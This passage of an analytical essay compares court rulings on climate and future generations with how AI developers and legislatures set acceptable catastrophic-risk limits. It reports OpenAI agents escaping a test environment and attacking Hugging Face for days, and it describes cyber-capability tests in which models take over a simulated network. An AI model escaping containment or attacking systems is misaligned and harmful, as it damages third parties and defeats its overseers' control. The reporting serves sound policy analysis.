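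Officials have to give reasons only if somebody can sue, and American standing rules tend to exclude people who worry about the least likely and worst outcomes. The German approach is better because it lowers the required probability as the possible harm grows, and it excludes invented catastrophes by requiring a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. An American court that did the same could still have dismissed *Sancho*, but it would have had to explain what was wrong with the plaintiffs' account.

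## How courts protect future generations

Many of the people most exposed to a slow disaster are too young to vote or not yet born. Courts in several countries have ordered governments to do more to protect them, mostly in climate cases. Plaintiffs have relied on constitutional rights, human rights treaties and the state's duty of care in negligence law. Some have also used the public trust doctrine, an old principle that the state holds resources such as shorelines on behalf of everyone, including later generations.

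### Forests and emissions

The best-known early case is *Oposa v. Factoran*. In 1990 a group of Filipino children, represented by their parents, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to cancel every logging licence in the country. They said the licences covered 3.89 million hectares, although only about 850,000 hectares of virgin rainforest were left. They relied on their constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology". A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because it raised a political question, but the Philippine Supreme Court revived it in 1993 and let the children sue for unborn generations as well as their own. The court reasoned that each generation owes the next a healthy environment, and that children also perform this duty when they assert their own right to one, in a passage reproduced by HURIGHTS Osaka (1993), a human rights centre.

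Courts in Bangladesh and India have cited the ruling, but it didn't cancel any licences. It sent the case back for trial, and the plaintiffs never pursued it. The children could have sued for themselves alone, so the court did not need to mention the unborn.

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly and won a court order in 2015 under the state's duty of care. Higher courts kept the order but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that the rights to life and to private and family life oblige a state to act against a real and immediate risk, even if the harm will come only in the long term. The government objected that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the problem. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own share.

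The court based that share on climate science and on what governments had endorsed. In a 2007 report, the UN's climate panel had described how to keep warming within 2°C, with rich countries cutting emissions 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The Netherlands had planned a 30 per cent cut until 2011, then lowered its target to 20 per cent and never explained why that was enough. The court upheld an order for a cut of at least 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the government.

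### Neubauer and the carbon budget

Germany's climate act of 2019 required a 55 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050, but it set no yearly limits after 2030. Young Germans, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, complained to the constitutional court, as did people living on or near the German coast and people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

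The court rejected the young Germans' most obvious argument, that the act failed to protect their lives. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that parliament has wide discretion in how it protects people. A court can intervene only if parliament has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short. Laws that restrict freedom face a stricter test, because they must be proportionate. The young Germans won because the court treated the act as a threat to their future freedom.

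The court reasoned from the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the warming it causes is practically irreversible. Any limit on warming therefore leaves a fixed amount that people can still emit, called a carbon budget. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. As the budget runs out, the constitution will require ever stricter limits on activities that still emit carbon dioxide, which at present include almost everything people do.

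A government advisory council put Germany's budget from 2020 at 6.7 billion tonnes, for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75°C. The act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which about 88 per cent would be carbon dioxide:

7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 billion tonnes used by 2030

6.7 − 6.2 = 0.5 billion tonnes left.

Germany would still be emitting about half a billion tonnes a year in 2030, so the rest of its carbon budget would last about a year. After that, the young would face what the complainants called an "emergency stop". A ban on petrol cars is a severe restriction unless people can already take an electric train, so the state has to start early enough for such alternatives to develop.

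The court did not strike down the 2030 target, because it accepted that the true budget might be larger or smaller than 6.7 billion tonnes. But it held that parliament could not take such a risk with people's future freedom without planning for it, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how targets would continue after 2030.

The court said that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people who do not yet exist hold no rights that anyone could enforce for them. Young Germans won protection against harsh climate policy. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who are far more exposed to climate change, did not, because German restrictions would never apply to them. The court left open whether Germany has a duty to protect them from warming, and said that Germany had met any such duty.

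### Older women, young Americans and the problem of redress

KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, argued that heatwaves were especially dangerous to its members. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland's weak climate policy violated the right to private and family life. The court read that right as including protection from climate change's serious effects on health and quality of life. It also found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to consider the association's case. It held that the association could act for people at risk, but that four women who had sued as individuals did not have a strong enough personal stake.

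*Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) explains that this judgment requires governments to work out a national carbon budget or an equivalent, and to set targets consistent with 1.5°C. Switzerland could choose its own measures. The court said the convention's duties are owed to people now alive, but noted that later generations will probably bear a heavier burden and have no part in today's decisions.

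In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people sued the state under its constitution, which promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". Montana had forbidden its agencies to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. The plaintiffs won at trial in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the result in December 2024, rejecting the argument that Montana could neglect its duty because others pollute too. Agencies could no longer ignore emissions in their reviews, but the court did not order Montana to reduce its emissions.

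In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015, relying on the public trust and on a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They wanted a court to order a national plan for phasing out fossil fuels. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was harming them and that federal policy had contributed, but it dismissed the case by two votes to one because it could not remedy their injury. Their own experts agreed that ending American emissions would not by itself stop climate change. The majority also thought that supervising such a plan would involve judges in energy policy for decades, which was beyond their power. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences as an asteroid approaches. The case ended without a trial in March 2025, when the Supreme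 Court declined to hear it.

The redress problem would be smaller for the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone if it ran only in the United States under a federal licence, because cancelling the licence would remove the whole risk. But if ten countries ran it, an American court order would remove only a tenth of the risk. The Dutch court's answer, that each country must do its part, would suit that situation better than the reasoning in *Juliana*.

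A harm that threatens everybody can be hard to sue over. The Max Planck Society's *Climate protection by court decision* describes how the EU's top court refused to relax its rule that a measure must concern plaintiffs individually, even for climate change. The German court took the more sensible view that a person can be individually affected even if everyone else in the country is too.

### The advisory opinions of 2025

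In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question without deciding a dispute. The court advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate and may have to pay compensation if they fail. *Save the planet*, by the campaign group Germanwatch, points out that this can include harm from producing or subsidising fossil fuels. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, reports that 141 states later voted in the UN General Assembly to endorse the opinion.

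The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate in a May 2025 opinion. A divided court added that international law absolutely forbids human conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. This may be the closest an international court has come to a general rule against ending humanity's future. In 1996, by comparison, the International Court of Justice could not say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. But the Inter-American court did not say how likely the damage must be for conduct to be forbidden, so its rule sets no acceptable level of risk.

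IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026) lists nine decisions by September 2026 in which judges used the opinions. Costa Rica's constitutional chamber gave the government 18 months to include climate change in its environmental assessments. A court in The Hague found that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered new emissions targets and a climate adaptation plan for the island. The Dutch government has appealed. A Canadian judge struck out a claim that challenged nearly 1,900 legal provisions, but let the plaintiffs try again.

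The European Court of Human Rights cited the Inter-American opinion in a case about Norwegian oil licences, but still ruled for Norway. The judges in that case and the Bonaire case cited the opinion along with several other authorities, so it is hard to know whether the opinion influenced either ruling.

### What governments did afterwards

The Netherlands met its court-ordered target in 2020. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* reports that the government doubled that year's subsidies for green energy to €4 billion and ordered a coal plant to close by the end of 2019 instead of 2024. But Covid lockdowns also cut emissions in 2020, and the country no longer met the target when emissions rose again.

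Germany responded faster. According to University College Cork, an amended act with a 65 per cent target for 2030 took effect in August 2021, 16 months before the court's deadline. The court had not required a stricter 2030 target. The EU was raising its own target at about the same time, and a German election was approaching, so the ruling alone does not explain the change. In 2024 parliament loosened the act's yearly limits for individual sectors. Montana's legislature also passed laws in 2025 that narrowed the range of emissions that agencies must assess.

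Despite the famous victories, most challenges to a government's overall climate policy that reached a country's highest court have not produced results favourable to climate action. Setzer and Higham count at least 49 such cases, of which 18 had favourable results and 31 did not. After Neubauer, young activists brought similar complaints against individual German states, but the court dismissed them all in early 2022, as Euronews (2025) reports. It held that the states were not independently responsible for meeting the national targets.

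### The objection that judges are making policy

Critics argue that elected politicians should choose climate targets, because the choice affects who pays more for heating, which industries close and how much money is left for hospitals. A parliament can weigh all of these, whereas a court hears one dispute at a time, and voters can't remove judges who get the balance wrong. Judges may also stretch old texts to reach a result. The states that drafted the European Convention in 1950 were not thinking about emissions, and those that signed the Paris Agreement deliberately let each country choose its own cuts. Tim Eicke, who cast the only dissenting vote on the main point in KlimaSeniorinnen, thought the majority had gone well beyond what the convention allowed.

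A parliament also can't easily correct such a ruling. Eckes (2025) observes in *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* that several European courts have given duties to cut emissions a higher legal rank than ordinary state action. So a new majority cannot remove those duties by passing an ordinary law.

Swiss politicians had particular reason to object, because their citizens vote directly on climate laws. Voters rejected one in 2021 and approved a net-zero target in 2023. In declarations adopted in June 2024, both chambers of parliament accused the European court of judicial activism and said Switzerland saw no reason to do more, since it already met the judgment's requirements. The Swiss government also said the country complied. The Committee of Ministers, through which European governments supervise the court's judgments, was not satisfied and asked for more information.

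Defenders of these rulings usually argue that the courts are enforcing limits that states have already accepted. The Dutch judges said that protecting people's rights, even against the government, is an essential part of a democratic state. The German judges said that the constitution protects the environment because elections encourage short-term thinking and future generations have no voice in politics. This reasoning resembles that of the American legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1980 that judges should mostly leave policy to legislatures but step in for people whom the democratic process shuts out. Children and people not yet born are obvious examples.

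This defence works best for Neubauer, because many of the complainants were minors and the court used parliament's own temperature goal. It is weaker for Urgenda, where the judges enforced a target that parliament had rejected, although governments had repeatedly endorsed the range it came from. It is weakest for KlimaSeniorinnen, whose members could vote in both referendums. Here too, judges are easier to defend when they require a plan than when they choose the plan themselves.

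The Swiss reaction suggests that fears of rule by judges are exaggerated, since a parliament can openly defy an international court with little consequence. For the same reason, people who fear a catastrophe can't count on such a court to stop a determined government.

### Whether Neubauer carries over to extinction

A plaintiff who tried to use Neubauer against the example technology would have trouble showing that it threatened later freedom. The young Germans won because emissions today would mean harsher restrictions on them later. Extinction would leave nobody to restrict, and if the disaster never happened, people in 2100 would be no less free because their grandparents had run the risk.

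A parliament could create a budget for the risk of extinction. Suppose it allowed a total of 1 in 10,000 per century. Ten technologies like the example would use all of it in a decade:

10 technologies × 10 years × 0.000001 = 0.0001.

Using up a century's risk budget in one decade looks like the unfair division in *Neubauer*, since people would have to do without the technologies for the next 90 years, but parliament could renew a risk budget. Physics limits a carbon budget, whereas this one would run out only because of parliament's own rule. Carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will still be warming the planet in 2100, but a gamble that humanity survived in 2030 has no effect on anyone in 2100. If the decade ended safely, parliament could therefore start a new budget, and the next decade would be no more dangerous than the last.

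The evidence on extinction from AI is also much weaker than the evidence on climate change. The German judges had the UN climate panel's estimates and still would not treat the carbon budget as exact. For extinction from AI, specialists' and superforecasters' probability estimates differ by a factor of eight. The court said that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of possible serious or irreversible harm, even when the science is uncertain. This duty would help a plaintiff with a plausible account of the danger, but it would not settle how much risk the court should allow.

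The reasoning in Neubauer applies better to decisions that nobody can undo than to the example technology, which a later generation could switch off. If a government let a laboratory publish an easy recipe for a deadly virus, later governments could not withdraw it and might have to monitor every biology laboratory or, in Bostrom's extreme scenario, every citizen. Allowing publication would therefore restrict later people's freedom much as using up a carbon budget does.

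Living people have a more direct argument against a risk of sudden extinction, because the disaster would kill them too. *Neubauer* cites the collider case for the state's duty to prevent environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". The collider case required that science practically rule out an apocalyptic result, which is a stricter test than the one the climate act passed. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had also said that if the government has assessed the science responsibly, judges have no standard for replacing that assessment with their own. So, as in *Heckler*, a lawsuit would have the best chance against a government that had hardly looked at the danger.

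A court that counted only living people's right to life would ignore everyone who might have lived after them. The state's general duty to future generations could cover those people, but nobody can sue on behalf of the unborn to enforce it.

Neubauer is more useful on who should set the limit. The court held that parliament itself had to set the total emissions allowed after 2030, rather than merely approve a decision made by the government, because passing a law involves a public debate. The same reasoning should apply to setting an acceptable chance of killing everyone, which matters at least as much. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, however, the court had let parliament leave detailed safety standards to regulators so that protection could keep up with science. The two rulings are compatible if parliament decides how much risk is acceptable and regulators decide which designs meet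 that limit.

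## How AI developers set their own risk limits

No parliament has set an acceptable chance of catastrophe for advanced AI. The companies that build it have written their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also agreed to define these thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks.

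### From a danger to a release decision

A framework starts with a few dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. For each danger, the developer describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

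OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly uses "critical capability levels". In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" for some dangers.

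The developer then tests its models against the thresholds. In one test, a model has to break into and take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models released in April 2026 on this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's result triggered no requirements under it, but Anthropic still gave the model only to selected organisations.

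If a model crosses a threshold, or the developer can't show that it hasn't, the developer adds safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests, wider access for vetted users only, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. It later rated two Astra models Critical and still released them to the public. The company can therefore release even a model that reaches the top threshold if it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

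### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors and have no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

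At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model's broad release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 version of the framework left updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether these bodies oversee the company's decisions or only advise on them.

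Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can change its own risk limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's precautions would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place in time.

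Anthropic's new policy drops the promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

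The argument is coherent, and Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But the company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up its firmest commitment as a precaution, without needing approval from anyone outside its own governance.

### A threshold in place of a probability

None of these companies' thresholds specifies an acceptable chance of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where American guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours, and with British nuclear limits on the yearly risk of death. The aviation regulator sets that figure, not the manufacturers. AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need to do so and how well the safeguards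 work.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to start a pandemic, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is about 0.1 per cent. A new model raises a group's chance to 1 in 10,000, but the developer's safeguards keep 90 of the groups from using it. The yearly chance is then about

(90 × 0.00001) + (10 × 0.0001) = 0.0019,

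or 0.19 per cent. If a successful attack would kill a million people on average, releasing the model adds 900 expected deaths a year. A developer that calls these safeguards sufficient has accepted those 900 deaths, even if nobody there has done the sum. If 1,000 groups were trying, the same model with the same safeguards would add 9,000.

A few companies specify how bad an outcome has to be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Elon Musk's company xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined such a figure with a probability. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but did not put a number on "severe".

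Developers also tend to judge each danger separately. A company that accepted a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of disaster from each of five independent dangers would accept a total yearly chance of about 0.5 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues report that frameworks often have no method for adding up the risks, or leave the method implicit.

### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between its risk and a baseline the developer chooses. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Other possible baselines are human experts, the company's previous model and whatever competitors have already released.

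A baseline with a fixed date at least does not change. If companies instead compare each new model with the latest ones on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk grows. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, though no company has approved an increase of more than 10 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect.

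Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". It said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Marginal-risk reasoning is sometimes right. If anyone can already download a model that helps people make a weapon, withholding a second one protects hardly anybody. But when several companies are each preparing to release such a model, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, and together they create a danger that none of them counts as its own. Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. If the company relies on marginal risk when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its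 models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These disclosures let readers see the company's reasoning, but they don't reduce the total risk readers face.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Other members of the team then checked the 780 scores for consistency.

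Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, the median was 18, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54.

Most of the companies scored less than 10 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the best, Meta, scored 22. Almost all scored zero for seeking public input or other outside guidance, such as a regulator's, on their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. These scores fall well short of what the companies agreed to in Seoul. By contrast, ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for having a defined procedure for release decisions.

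The overall scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and SaferAI, as the study discloses, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study also graded Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the current one. The near-universal zeros for outside input are harder to dispute, because they record an omission from the text. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside experts to review some of the company's risk reports, but still not for consulting the public or a regulator on how much risk is tolerable.

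### Putting the thresholds in one currency

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can check. For deliberate misuse, they would translate each company's wording into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They estimate this with and without the AI model and add up the differences. For a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, available to any customer, they get about $67.9 billion of added harm a year. To stay under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut people's effective access for harmful purposes to

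$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 per cent

of what unrestricted public access would allow. It might do this by checking customers' identities, monitoring what they do and blocking dangerous requests.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the number is shaky, since most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They scale their figures to a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from scams and common malware, which defenders' AI may be good at stopping. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that, $18.25 billion in added harm would remain, and the developer would still have to cut harmful access to about 5.5 per cent.

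The formula makes the $1 billion limit explicit, which is an improvement on "sufficiently minimized", but the limit is a choice too. It comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which refers to the damage from a single incident, and Anterola and colleagues use it as a rough benchmark for a whole year's harm. No legislature has decided that $1 billion a year of extra cybercrime is tolerable.

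The minimum threshold they propose for cyberattacks doesn't depend on these sums. A model would need extra safeguards if it could complete the 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. Both April 2026 models had met that threshold before the proposal came out. For automated AI research, they suggest watching for a jump in the pace of AI progress. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number, so the method can't yet produce a limit for the misuse most likely to kill people on a civilization-wide scale.

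### What executives' probabilities measure

Some executives publish no probability in their frameworks but give one in interviews. In September 2025 Amodei said at an event held by the news site Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has declined to give a number but says the chance isn't zero.

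Amodei's figure is a personal judgment about how AI as a whole will turn out, including other companies' models, deliberate misuse and governments' mistakes. He gave no date and didn't define "really, really badly", which could cover a permanent dictatorship or an economic collapse as well as extinction, so his figure can't be compared with the forecasters' estimates of extinction. It is still alarming, because even if extinction made up only a hundredth of that 25 per cent, the risk of it would be 0.25 per cent. That is 25 times the risk added over a century by the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone.

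The figure also doesn't measure the risk from Anthropic's own models, or the risk Amodei finds acceptable. Someone could believe that the chance of disaster would be 26 per cent without Anthropic and is 25 per cent with it, and conclude that the company makes the world safer by building AI. That conclusion depends on the one-point difference, which is much harder to estimate than the total. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but doesn't require a number for either.

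### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must plan for the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. Each developer sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

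The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the penalty is for breaking the developer's own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law may even encourage vagueness, because precise limits give the state more to enforce than a promise to act "as appropriate".

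New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That would have let a court or regulator judge whether a risk was unreasonable, though the bill set no numerical limit. Later amendments removed the ban, so the final law leaves that judgment to the developer.

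Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own commitments. But Illinois has set no maximum probability of catastrophe, so a developer with lax limits could pass an audit by keeping to them.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which they can show they meet by signing a code of practice. Signatories must set and justify criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and hold back any model that doesn't meet them. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests miss an ability or people get round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often fail to leave one. The EU's AI Office can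 question a company's reasoning and has had the power to impose fines since August 2026, so a public body can at least object to a limit that seems too loose.

The European code sets no maximum probability, and a developer may express a risk in a word such as "moderate". In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the California law and the code. The framework has one section on determining whether systemic risks are acceptable and another on risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. European law requires OpenAI to have such criteria and defend them, but lets OpenAI propose them.

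## Whether AI developers may decide, and proposals to move the decision

When the law lets AI companies choose their own risk limits, a few executives set the limit for everyone, though they seldom claim a right to do so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked governments for binding rules. But his essays also give the best reasons for developers to proceed before such rules exist, and together those reasons make a serious case for leaving the decision with developers, at least for now.

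### The case for developers

Developers know their models better than any official does. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A detailed law written in 2023 or 2024, when it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take, might have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

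Governments are also slow. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei writes that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses".

Meanwhile, people die of diseases that AI might help to cure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI will one day prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay costs 20 million lives. A 0.25 per cent chance of extinction has the same expected toll:

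0.0025 × 8,000,000,000 = 20,000,000.

A company that stops may also achieve nothing, because others would build the same systems. Amodei argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so building it isn't like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a safety practice, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies adopt it too. If this works, a careful developer makes AI safer by taking part in its development.

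Finally, the law allows developers to decide. Legislators in California and elsewhere considered AI's catastrophic risks and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports rather than ban anything, so a developer that complies has done what elected representatives asked.

### How far these reasons go

Estlund argues that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over other people, and this applies to developers who know their systems well but endanger others with them. Developers' knowledge also has gaps. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Many of the people who know the systems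 best also want AI development to slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026) report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown.

Even a legislature that acts slowly can set up an agency that acts quickly. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after its second fatal crash, though several other countries had acted sooner. Amodei himself wants AI regulation modelled on that agency, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. The slowness of legislatures is therefore a better reason to delegate power to officials in advance than to leave it with companies.

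A delay would lead to deaths, but the number would be the same whoever ordered it. By the calculation above, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. The AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put that chance at 3 per cent by 2100, so on their estimate the year would have to remove a twelfth of the risk. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, it would have to remove about two-thirds. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". A legislature could weigh the deaths against the reduction in risk as well as a company could, and patients harmed by the delay could vote its members out.

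Requiring a company to publish its risk limits does not mean that legislators agree with them. New York's legislature voted to forbid unreasonable risks, but later amendments removed the ban.

Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that if even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. If the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, developers are choosing it for everyone else, so it matters more who can overrule them.

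### Risking everyone without asking

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that what the leading AI companies are doing is morally impermissible. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was then facing about whether to release GPT-5. Both the benefits and the possible loss were far greater in Altman's case, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people he might endanger. OpenAI released GPT-5 without disaster, but, as with Trinity, the good outcome doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to take the risk.

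Like Hansson, Häggström rejects giving every person a veto. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Hardly any policy has ever met that standard. A legislature could meet a weaker one by holding an ordinary vote on how much risk to accept, but none has done so.

He also warns against letting each person apply a private limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that someone would accept in return for its benefits, and put his own at 2 per cent. If companies accepted a separate 2 per cent risk for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

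0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49,

so humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Successive models probably don't carry separate risks of the same size, since most of the danger would come from the few that go well beyond anything before them. Still, the sum shows why a limit that sounds tolerable for one decision has to cover everyone's decisions together.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that any legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a technology this transformative, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone. In a CBS interview in September, Amodei said he could accept oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments, but that it would be "the work of years". He has written that the kind of AI he worries about could arrive as soon as 2027.

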